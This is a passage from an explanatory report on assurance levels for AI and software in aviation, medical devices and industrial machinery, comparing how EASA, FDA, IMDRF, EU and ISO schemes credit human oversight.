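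However, the two dimensions are not fully independent. If a person previously checked the AI's output before it took effect, giving the AI authority to act removes that check and makes the same error more likely to cause harm. Giving it that authority can also make a failure more severe, because a person who has only been watching is less ready to take over.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to some of this in principle. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited authority over operations in safety-critical settings. That position seems to exclude Level 2 altogether. Autopilots have flown aircraft under supervision for generations, so the objection cannot be to automatic action as such. The association also objects to opacity, which is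 a stronger argument because a pilot can learn the rules an autopilot follows, but a large neural network has no comparable set of rules to learn.

### What EASA would accept in 2024

Issue 02 limited AI to less critical functions. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, EASA would at first accept no airborne AI component containing items at level A or B. For ground systems, it excluded SWAL 1 and 2 and AL 1 to 3. AL 3 usually corresponds to airborne level C, which EASA did accept, so the AL limit was a little stricter than the airborne one. For unsupervised learning, in which the model finds patterns in data without known answers, EASA would accept only level D, SWAL 4 or AL 5.

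EASA also said that nobody should reduce the assurance level of items inside AI components. Without this rule, a manufacturer could have paired a neural network with an independent conventional system, developed the network at level C and used it in a function whose failure would be catastrophic. EASA was cautious because it had little operational experience with its own guidance and could not yet tell applicants how to meet some of the most demanding objectives. It expected to revisit the rule as it gained experience.

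Tests that execute every statement help engineers assess a conventional program, because different inputs take different paths through it. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test can execute all of its code and show almost nothing about its behaviour. Engineers instead need to examine the training data and how well the model handles inputs it has never seen. EASA therefore proposed "learning assurance", which adds checks on data, training and the trained model to the usual development work.

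It is still uncertain how high an assurance level machine learning can meet. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite studies that fitted machine learning into conventional development assurance up to level C for selected uses, including a model that recognises runway signs. They conclude that standard verification methods are not enough at higher levels. EASA's limit therefore roughly matched the highest level supported by published evidence.

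### Turning model error into a failure probability

Issue 02 also gave steps for turning a model's errors into a failure probability that a safety assessment can use. In outline, the applicant first defines which errors matter, because an error of 10 centimetres in a runway position may be harmless while one of 10 metres may not be. The applicant then tests how often the model makes a dangerous error and adds a margin for unseen inputs. Next, the applicant accounts for the effect of the surrounding system, such as a filter that discards implausible outputs. Finally, the applicant converts errors per output into failures per flight hour.

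That last conversion can produce daunting numbers. Collision-avoidance equipment updates its advice about once a second, or 3,600 times per flight hour. Suppose that each dangerous error would cause a major failure condition, with its target of one in 100,000 hours, and that errors are independent. The model may then make only one dangerous error in 360 million outputs:

10⁻⁵ per hour ÷ 3,600 outputs per hour ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per output

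By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a developer would need more than a billion test cases without a dangerous error even for level C, which is two levels below the strictest.

In practice, errors are correlated because the view from an aircraft hardly changes from one second to the next. A model that misreads a wet runway will probably keep misreading it. This makes the arithmetic less discouraging, since 20 wrong outputs in a row may count as one failure. But a filter designed to ignore a single odd output will let the whole run of errors through.

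The margin for unseen inputs is the weakest part. EASA asked for a bound on how much worse a model may perform in service than in testing, but Christensen and colleagues point out that it also acknowledged that statistical theory usually gives bounds too loose to be useful for large neural networks. An applicant can therefore follow every step and still end up with a bound that is correct but far too high.

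Christensen and colleagues avoided the estimate. They worked with simplified versions of ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system whose advice comes from a table too large for current aircraft computers. They trained neural networks to reproduce the table, checked them against every entry, and stored the right answers to the entries they got wrong in a small correction table. On average, the networks were right for 99.65% of entries in the horizontal version and 97.77% in the vertical one. With a correction table, even a poor network would give correct answers, though the table would have to be larger.

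The method works only because the right answer to every input already exists. Nobody could list every head CT scan or every view of a runway. Even for collision avoidance, the guarantee covers only a grid of points, and the system has to round each aircraft's real position to the nearest one. The horizontal version also fixes both aircraft at a single speed, and the full system would have about 10,000 times as many states. The approach answers EASA's demands for verification well, but it does not by itself lift the limit on levels A and B.

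### The rules since 2025

Issue 02 was guidance. On 10 November 2025, EASA began turning it into regulation by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that was open for comment for three months. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

EASA told Halldale that the proposal still classifies AI by its authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion, as for conventional systems. The proposal also deliberately limits how critical an AI system may be at first, so the caution of 2024 has carried over into the draft rules. Safety-related AI may not keep learning while in operation, so developers have to train a new version offline and introduce it as a controlled change.

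AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described a two-stage proposal. NPA 2025-07 provides a general framework, and a second notice is to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. The affected rules listed in EASA's terms of reference include those on aircrew, the licensing of air traffic controllers, air traffic services and aerodromes. EASA planned the second notice for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but the agency's list of its AI publications, prepared for a conference in September 2026, includes only the first. Until the second is in force, a company has detailed draft specifications but no binding rule on how they apply to, for instance, a control tower.

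EASA (2026) proposed wider technical guidance in Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which was published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. It covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations with no human present. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA's announcement does not mention relaxing the limits on criticality. Approvals may still be years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050.

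Proposed Issue 03 also splits the objective on unseen inputs into two parts. Under the first, the applicant provides a bound in advance. Under the second, the applicant verifies afterwards how well the trained model generalises. Christensen and colleagues welcome the split because their exhaustive check satisfies the second part. They also note that large neural networks still cannot satisfy the first, so the problem remains for most AI.

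The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) instead distinguishes AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use. It favours introducing AI gradually, beginning with lower-risk applications. The FAA and NASA are also considering a more flexible route to approval for software that existing standards do not suit. An applicant would argue that a product has three "overarching properties": its specification captures what people need (intent), it meets that specification under foreseeable conditions (correctness), and anything it contains beyond what the specification requires does no unacceptable harm (innocuity).

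Paul and colleagues tested this kind of argument on their runway system with FAA funding, after an earlier study at level D. They call the results promising, but they assigned level A for the research, and no authority has accepted the system at that level. They also state that their report is not FAA policy.

Europe and the United States are waiting for the same technical standard, which EUROCAE and the American engineering body SAE are writing jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators are expected to recognise it as a means of compliance, which would let companies meet the future rules by following it. The standard would build on the existing ones for airborne software and hardware and add a development process for machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*,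 2025), and it was still a draft in October 2026 (Tan, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, 2026).

### One tool, two allocations

The example below uses an AI aid for sequencing arriving aircraft. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) assesses one such prototype, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which is not yet in live use. The allocation in the example is invented, and an air traffic service provider would base its own on local traffic and procedures.

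Suppose a dozen aircraft are approaching one runway. The aid proposes their landing order and the distance between them, and the controller gives the pilots instructions by radio. This is Level 1B because the controller makes and carries out every decision.

The assessors begin with the ways the aid could fail. It might stop working, leaving the controller to sequence the aircraft by hand, as controllers do today. It might propose an inefficient order, which wastes fuel. Or it might have the wrong type for the leading aircraft and propose a gap of three nautical miles where five are needed. A heavy aircraft leaves strong swirling air behind it, and a smaller one that follows too closely can roll out of control near the ground. The worst credible effect is an accident, so this failure belongs in class 1 and determines the assurance level.

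Next, they judge how likely such an error is to end in an accident. The controller knows the spacing rules and can see the aircraft type on the radar display. A controller who misses the mistake still has time to notice the small gap as the aircraft approach, and the following crew may realise what is ahead of them. On-board collision warnings do not help, because they detect other aircraft, not disturbed air. The assessors rate an accident "very unlikely", which gives SWAL 3.

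If the provider lets the AI send its instructions directly to the aircraft by data link, while the controller watches and can override them, the system moves to Level 2A.

| | Controller gives the instructions | AI gives the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| AI level | 1B | 2A |
| Worst effect of too small a gap | Accident (class 1) | Accident (class 1) |
| Remaining safeguards | Controller's check before the instruction, controller's monitoring after it, the crew | Controller's monitoring after the instruction, the crew |
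| Likelihood that the error leads to an accident | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Software level | SWAL 3 | SWAL 2 |
| Within EASA's 2024 limits? | Yes | No |

The level rises because the provider has removed the controller's check before the instruction. The model, its error rate and the worst effect are unchanged. If the controller also stopped watching, an accident might become "very possible" and the level would rise to SWAL 1.

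Giving the AI this authority can also make other failures more serious. If the AI stops working in the Level 1B version, the controller already has the traffic in mind and loses only some help. In the Level 2A version, the controller suddenly has to take over a dozen aircraft that the AI has been directing. That could raise the severity of the failure from a slight increase in workload to a serious incident. The assessors would also have to consider new failures, such as an instruction sent to the wrong aircraft, or one that contradicts what the controller has just said on the radio.

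The Level 1B result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the "very unlikely" judgement assumes that the controller checks each gap. If simulator trials showed that busy controllers accept almost every proposal without looking, the right judgement would be "possible". The advisory tool would then also need SWAL 2 and would fall outside the limits of Issue 02, even though its software and official AI level had not changed. EASA similarly states in its 2026 paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

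A developer in this position could add a conventional program that compares each proposed gap with the spacing rules and blocks any that are too small. This would make the tool safer. Engineers know how to assure such a program to SWAL 2, and fatigue would not affect it as it does a person. However, adding the program might not allow the AI to stay at SWAL 3, because EASA might treat that as the kind of reduction it has ruled out. The developer would do well to ask EASA before building it.

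Even a correct assurance level does not establish that an operation is safe. Stroeve and colleagues point out that functional hazard assessment produces requirements for developing a system, but cannot show in detail whether a particular way of working is safe enough. Controllers, pilots and software react to one another, and a sequence that is safe at one moment may become dangerous after two aircraft slow down and the crew of a third misses a call. The researchers therefore want assessors to study the whole operation, in ordinary traffic as well as during failures, and to begin while the design is still easy to change.

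## Setting the assurance level in healthcare

Manufacturers and regulators grade a medical AI system several times for different purposes, rather than assigning it a single assurance level as in aviation. A clinician's review, such as a radiologist's, can lower some of these grades but not others.

| Scheme | What it decides | Can a clinician's review lower the grade? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Which risks the manufacturer must reduce, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, if the manufacturer can show that the review reduces the risk |
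| IEC 62304, classes A to C | How rigorously developers must design and test the software | Yes, as a safeguard outside the software |
| International grid, categories I to IV | Nothing by itself, but regulators use it as a common reference | Yes, if the clinician's role is part of the intended use |
| EU classes I, IIa, IIb and III | How closely an outside body examines the device before sale | The rule does not mention it, but a common reading allows it |
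| FDA's four criteria | Whether US device law applies at all | Yes, except for software that analyses images or signals, or supports urgent decisions |

### Risk management and software classes

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, reduces the risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but sets no numerical limits.

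Likelihood is difficult to estimate for software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, addresses this in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). The document notes that there is no broad consensus on how to calculate the probability of a software failure, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the probability of the later steps that lead to harm. For the head-CT tool, the assessor assumes that the tool has missed the bleed. This is cautious about the software, but it makes the result depend heavily on the estimate of how often the radiologist will miss the bleed too.

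IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, also has developers assume that the software will fail. Under the 2015 amendment, they then consider safeguards outside the software, such as a hardware alarm, an independent program or a clinical procedure. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software is in class A. Otherwise, it is in class B if the worst possible harm is a non-serious injury, and in class C if it is serious injury or death. Class B requires a documented architecture and integration tests, and class C adds a detailed design for each software unit.

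A human safeguard can therefore move software straight from class C to class A. The maker of the head-CT tool might argue that a radiologist reads every scan, so a bleed the tool fails to mark creates no unacceptable risk. This resembles the "very unlikely" judgement in air traffic control, but here the whole classification can depend on it. An assessor should keep the tool in class C unless the maker has evidence of how often radiologists find the bleeds the tool misses. Even class C mainly covers the code, and, as with airborne software, a thorough design document shows little about whether a neural network has learned to recognise a bleed.

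### The international grid

IMDRF (2014) sorts stand-alone medical software into four categories by the patient's condition and how much the software's output influences the clinical decision. Category IV has the highest impact.

| What the output does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
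| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Software treats or diagnoses if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It drives clinical management if it helps someone to diagnose or treat, sorts patients by urgency, or detects early signs of disease. It informs clinical management if it only offers options or gathers information, without triggering near-term action.

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. Treatment for a serious condition is not normally urgent, so the user has a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. The grid's grading of the condition, like its grading of the output, therefore reflects oversight to some extent.

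A tool that diagnoses bleeds by itself would be in category IV, but one that only helps a radiologist diagnose them would be in category III. The lower category depends on the manufacturer's statement of intended use, not on how radiologists behave. IMDRF lists users' reliance on the output and their ability to detect errors among the factors that affect safety, but neither changes the category. If radiologists accept every result without checking it, the tool is in effect making the diagnosis, yet it stays in category III.

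The 2025 document supplements this grid. It also covers software inside hardware devices, which the 2014 grid leaves out, and describes degrees of autonomy from software that a user merely consults to software that acts with no user involved. It gives manufacturers questions to consider rather than a new table of categories. These include whether the user has time to review an output and whether frequent alerts will make users ignore them.

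IMDRF also recommends categorising software before counting any risk controls, whereas under IEC 62304 developers count external safeguards before assigning a class. If a hospital adds a second reader to catch missed bleeds, the IEC 62304 class could fall, but the IMDRF category should not change.

Many claims about human review overlook the cases that reviewers never see. In one of the document's examples, software searches patient records for signs of prediabetes, and a doctor reviews only the patients who score above a threshold. IMDRF considers the risk fairly low, because prediabetes develops slowly and routine care offers other chances to find it. If a hospital used the head-CT tool this way, with radiologists reading only the marked scans, their review could catch false alarms, but nobody would be in a position to notice a missed bleed.

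### European device classes

In the EU, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation determines the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that only monitors the body is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, interprets the rule in its guidance to mean that the class depends on what could happen if someone made a decision based on incorrect information. A June 2025 revision of the guidance left this structure unchanged,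 according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*.

Rule 11 has no explicit provision for lowering a tool's class when a clinician reviews its output, because the rule is written for software whose output someone uses to make a decision. On a strict reading, the head-CT tool is in class III, since a wrong decision about a bleed can kill. One example in the guidance supports this reading by placing software that analyses images for melanoma in class III.

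However, the guidance also refers manufacturers to the international grid for indications of the right class. Cite Medical's *Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11* concludes from the grid that software is at most class IIb if it aids a diagnosis for which the physician remains responsible, even for the most serious diseases. Software that makes the diagnosis directly may be in class III. A manufacturer can thus argue for a lower class by pointing out that the physician has the final say, without measuring how well physicians use that authority.

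The European Commission wants to relax the rule. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would make class I the starting point for medical software, with higher classes for listed situations. In *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, the German law firm Gleiss Lutz doubts that this would achieve its aim, because the wording is so broad that software used in "non-serious situations" could still end up in class IIa.

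The change would also affect oversight under the AI Act. An AI-based medical device generally counts as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it, and most class I devices need no such assessment. Software that moved into class I could therefore fall outside Article 14 as well, even though lawmakers decided in 2026 to keep medical devices under the Act.

### When software is not a device

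In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software can take it out of device regulation altogether. Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency explains how it applies this exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

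1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
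4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern the data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Vital signs that a nurse takes at separate visits generally do not form one. The head-CT tool analyses a medical image, so it fails Criterion 1 even if three radiologists reread every scan.

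Software that works from a radiologist's written findings can pass Criterion 1 but may fail a later criterion. In one of FDA's examples, software uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient to recommend whether to start a particular drug. The software is a device because it gives a specific treatment instruction for an urgent decision.

Criterion 4 is mostly about what the developer tells the user. FDA recommends describing in plain language the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how the developer built and tested the software. For each patient, the software should also show relevant unknowns, such as missing test results. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance emphasizes usability much more than the 2022 version did. Developers should put the most important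 information first and avoid overloading the reader.

Two of FDA's examples show how these explanations affect whether a program counts as a device. Both programs rank approved treatments using a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program gives doctors the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it can fall outside device law. Oncologists can use the reports to check why a drug is at the top of the list. The depression program does neither, so it is a device, and psychiatrists have to rely on its ranking without being able to check the reasons for it.

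### Urgent decisions and what changed in 2026

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the output independently. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may therefore fall outside FDA's requirements, while one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours may not.

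Urgent software was already subject to regulation under the 2022 edition of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, but for two reasons instead of one:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent decisions | Fail Criteria 3 and 4 | Fail Criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | Mainly under Criterion 3, with both time pressure and single answers as causes | Under Criterion 4, with only time pressure as a cause |
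| A single specific recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails Criterion 3, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails Criterion 3 | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for some longer-term scores |

Lawyers disagreed about what this meant for software used in time-critical decisions. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reported that FDA had removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, expanding what software could do without counting as a device. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reported that time-critical software remained a device. The National Law Review noted that one reference to time-critical decisions remained under Criterion 3 and suggested that it might have been left in by mistake. Mondaq's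 *A Relaxing 2026* concluded that FDA had moved the issue to Criterion 4, where it was now one factor to consider.

FDA's correction on 29 January settles most of this. The agency deleted the leftover reference under Criterion 3 to match its update of 6 January, but kept the statement under Criterion 4 that urgent uses do not qualify. Software that fails any one of the four criteria is a device. Mondaq was therefore right about the move to Criterion 4, but "factor" suggests more flexibility than FDA's wording allows. Some examples in the corrected guidance still attribute the failure of urgent software to "Criterion 3 or 4", which probably made the guidance harder for lawyers to interpret.

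The policy on single recommendations is a more substantial change. For example, a program may now suggest one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, if that antibiotic is the only clinically appropriate choice and the software meets the other criteria. The program is still legally a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices, including premarket review. In 2022, FDA warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer than when it offers a list of options. The new guidance omits that warning and cites no new evidence that clinicians have become better at questioning single answers.

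The National Law Review also points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. The developer will often make that judgement first. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. That description is fair for urgent decisions but understates the change for single recommendations.

### Should the ability to check replace premarket review?

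The argument for the exemption is that doctors have always used textbooks, guidelines and risk calculators without the FDA approving each one, and that software does a similar job if it sets out its sources and leaves the decision to a doctor. Premarket review also takes time and money, and may keep a useful tool from patients. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the new guidance as part of an effort to get such products, especially AI-enabled ones, to market faster.

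Some critics want an even wider exemption. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent* reports that regulatory attorney Brad Thompson objected to the 2022 test for time-critical decisions because Congress had not put it in the law. The four statutory criteria do not mention time, but the law requires that the professional can review the recommendation independently, which a doctor with seconds to act cannot do.

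DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, accepts the principle that clinicians should understand a recommendation, but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real. Criterion 4 concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, so a developer can meet it with excellent documentation even if no clinician reads it. FDA says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but sets no minimum rate at which clinicians must catch errors. Trials with physicians could measure how often they catch errors, but a developer whose product is exempt does not have to show FDA the results before selling it.

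The exemption's four criteria also leave out how badly a wrong recommendation could hurt the patient. The program that ranks cancer drugs can fall outside device law even though a poor choice of chemotherapy may be fatal. The government can still bring a type of software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but it must first give notice and allow comments.

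This reverses the usual order in safety engineering, where the worst credible harm determines how much evidence to require. The exemption is easiest to defend when the doctor has time to check, can understand the sources, and can correct a mistake before it does lasting damage. The FDA's criteria cover time and understanding but not whether the damage is reversible, so they exempt some software that assessors would examine closely if they went by severity.

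### Three systems under each scheme

The head-CT tool can be compared with two other systems. The first warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can kill within hours. The second automates insulin delivery for people with diabetes, using a sensor to measure glucose, software to calculate a dose, and a pump to deliver it. Too much insulin can make the wearer unconscious or kill them.

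The classifications below assume that the head-CT tool assists a radiologist and that the sepsis warning alerts a nurse or doctor.

| | Head-CT tool | Sepsis warning | Automated insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible harm | Death | Death | Death |
| IEC 62304 | C, unless external safeguards make the risk acceptable | C, unless external safeguards make the risk acceptable | C, unless external safeguards make the risk acceptable |
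| 2014 grid | III | III | Not covered |
| EU class | IIb or III | IIb or III | III |
| Device under FDA's criteria? | Yes: it analyses an image | Yes: it raises an urgent alarm | Yes: among other reasons, it analyses a glucose pattern |

All three systems can contribute to a death, but a clinician's review helps in different ways. A radiologist who reads every scan can find a bleed that the head-CT tool missed. A nurse who responds to sepsis alarms can dismiss a false one but gets no alarm for a missed case. The hospital could count nurses' ordinary observation of patients as a safeguard, provided that nurses keep it up rather than wait for the alarm.

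Automated insulin delivery leaves even less room for review. The person wearing the pump is also its overseer, and may be asleep when it gives the wrong dose. The 2014 grid does not cover software that drives a hardware device, so it gives these systems no category, even though they give a human the least chance to intervene. In the EU, Rule 22 puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, and software that controls a device cannot be in a lower class than the device.

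The schemes disagree most openly about a simpler insulin tool, a calculator that suggests a dose before a meal based on the patient's glucose, carbohydrates and expected exercise. The patient decides whether to take the dose. IMDRF put the calculator in category II in 2014 because treatment of the condition is not normally time-critical. FDA describes it in almost the same words but considers it a device, partly because it supports time-critical decisions. IMDRF seems to be judging the treatment of diabetes, which lasts for decades, while FDA seems to be judging the choice of a dose before a meal, which the patient has to make within minutes.

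The FDA's answer is more useful for assessing oversight, because an overseer has to catch the error before the patient takes the dose. The category II rating also fits poorly with another part of the 2014 framework, under which software for a serious condition counts as software for a critical one if lay people use it without professional support. This rule would move the calculator to category III, unless the patient's regular contact with a doctor counts as support.

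### Why aviation's targets do not carry over

Aviation reserves its highest severity class for failures that cause multiple deaths. A failure that kills a few people is usually classed as "hazardous", with a target of no more than one in 10 million flight hours. Harm from medical software usually affects one patient at a time, and a single death ranks at the top of a typical medical severity scale.

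A hospital could not meet aviation's targets even without AI. In the better case of the earlier invented example, one of 500 patients with a bleed went undiagnosed. If those 500 were among 10,000 patients scanned, that is one undiagnosed bleed per 10,000 scans. Many hospitals would be very pleased with that rate. It is numerically a thousand times aviation's target for a hazardous failure, though that target is set per flight hour rather than per scan.

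Human error is common in ordinary medical care. Radiologists working without software miss bleeds, and nurses overlook early sepsis. Regulators therefore compare a device's risks with its benefits, and a tool that makes frequent errors may still be worth using if more patients get the right treatment with it than without it. IMDRF likewise wants any regulatory assessment to weigh health benefits against risks. This comparison needs care because a tool can improve the average outcome while making things worse for one group of patients.

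Harm to one patient at a time is also easier to miss than a plane crash. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each treat 500 patients with bleeds a year, and that radiologists come to rely on the tool so much that they overlook ten of its misses per hospital each year instead of one. Each hospital then has nine more undiagnosed bleeds, spread over twelve months and several radiologists, and its staff may attribute them to chance. Across all the hospitals, there are 9,000 more.

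## Setting the assurance level in manufacturing

A factory machine can injure a worker beside it, or a defective part can get past inspection and injure someone outside the factory, such as the driver of a car whose brakes fail. To protect people from machines, engineers set a required reliability for each protective function. To protect them from defective parts, engineers rank the ways production can go wrong and decide which to deal with first.

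### The risk graph for machines

ISO 13849-1 is an international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. Designers apply it to one safety function at a time, such as stopping a blade when a hand crosses a light curtain. They answer three questions about the hazard, which Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain as follows:

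- Severity: would the injury normally heal (S1), or could it be permanent or fatal (S2)?
- Exposure: do people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there? If so, the answer is F2, otherwise F1.
- Avoidance: could a person get out of the way or limit the harm under specific conditions (P1), or is that scarcely possible (P2)?

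The answers lead through a branching diagram, the risk graph, to a required performance level from a, the lowest, to e:

| | F1, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P1 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight injury (S1) | a | b | b | c |
| Serious injury or death (S2) | c | d | d | e |

Going from slight to serious injury raises the level by two steps in every column, while more exposure and less chance of avoiding the hazard each raise it by one. A hazard that can kill therefore needs at least level c, even if people rarely go near it and can usually get away.

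Hauke and colleagues use a paper-cutting guillotine as an example. The operator lines up the paper by hand, a bar clamps it, and a hydraulic knife comes down. The knife can cut off a hand, the operator reaches under it all day, and it drops too fast to dodge, so the safety functions need level e. The operator could also brush against the knife when it is at rest, so the designers link it mechanically to the clamping bar, which covers the blade. This hazard therefore needs no safety function and has no assigned level.

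A designer may lower the level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely, and a good accident record on similar machines can count as evidence of this. Guillotines have a good record, but Hauke and colleagues don't allow the reduction, because those machines already have safety functions at level e, and a low accident rate under strong protection does not show that weaker protection would be enough. The 2023 edition of the standard makes the reduction harder to justify. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), designers should generally assume that the hazardous event will occur, and must justify and document any lower estimate.

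### What the levels mean in numbers

Each performance level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone. A parallel standard for machinery, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. The German industry association ZVEI explains that it takes its basic features from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The hourly rates of the two scales line up like this:

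| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between failures | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million | 3 |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which has no matching performance level.

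If 1,000 machines each run for 4,000 hours a year and only just meet level d, together they will have about four dangerous failures a year. Most will injure nobody, because an injury also requires a worker to be in the way before someone repairs the fault.

The rate applies to the whole chain from sensor through control logic to motor, and designers add up the rates of the parts. If opening a gate stops five motors, the total may exceed the limit, even though only two of the motors drive anything that could reach the person at the gate. Hauke and colleagues recommend counting only those two.

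To claim an assurance level, designers have to meet the required failure rate and also guard against mistakes in the specification and the software, which component failure rates do not reflect.

### What the worker's ability to escape is worth

In the risk graph, a worker's ability to avoid the hazard can lower the required assurance level by only one step. Medical software standards allow a much larger reduction, since a clinician's review can move a program from the strictest software class to the lightest.

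The conditions for claiming that step are mostly physical. DGUV lists five factors in the 2023 edition. Any one of three is enough to justify P2: the hazard develops too fast, the worker has no room to get away, or the worker cannot perceive it. The other two, unskilled users and a machine that is complex to operate, justify P2 only in combination with other unfavourable factors. If a blade falls faster than anyone can react, P2 is therefore justified even when the operators are well trained.

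When setting the required level, designers also have to ignore any means of escape that depends on the control system. For example, two rollers may normally turn in a direction that cannot trap a hand, but a control fault could reverse them and draw the hand in. An emergency stop button does not lower the required level of the other safeguards. Hauke and colleagues treat it as a complementary measure for when guards have failed or someone has defeated them.

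This is a cautious way to give credit for human behaviour, but it still depends on judgement. A designer who chooses P1 does not have to show that, say, 95 out of 100 workers would get clear in time. The severity scale is also coarse. A lost finger and the deaths of three people are both S2, so they get the same level if exposure and avoidance are the same.

### What ISO 10218:2025 asks of collaborative robots

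"Collaborative robot" usually means an arm that can work beside people without a fence. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, dropped the term in its 2025 edition. According to the component maker IDEC, the standard now refers to collaborative applications, which include at least one collaborative task. This makes sense for judging severity, because a light arm that is fairly harmless when holding a sponge becomes dangerous when holding a knife.

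Part 1 of the standard covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell around it, with an emphasis on risk assessment, according to The Robot Report. *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, a blog post by the robot arm manufacturer Universal Robots, reports that Part 1 now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. Part 2 is more explicit about the tool on the arm, the parts it handles and the intended use. According to the American standards institute ANSI, the new edition also sorts robots into two classes with their own functional safety requirements, sets a test for the maximum force of Class I robots, and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.

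The 2025 edition also incorporates the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for collaborative robots. One way to protect people is to limit the force and pressure of any contact, so that the arm can touch a person without injuring them. Another is to monitor how far away people are, and to slow or stop the arm before they can reach it.

That second approach depends heavily on time. Suppose that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a standard assumption, towards an arm moving at 2 metres per second. The sensor and controller take half a second to react, and the arm takes another half second to brake. The person walks for the full second, while the arm moves at full speed for half of it and then slows steadily to a stop:

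(1.6 × 1.0) + (2 × 0.5) + (½ × 2 × 0.5) = 3.1 metres

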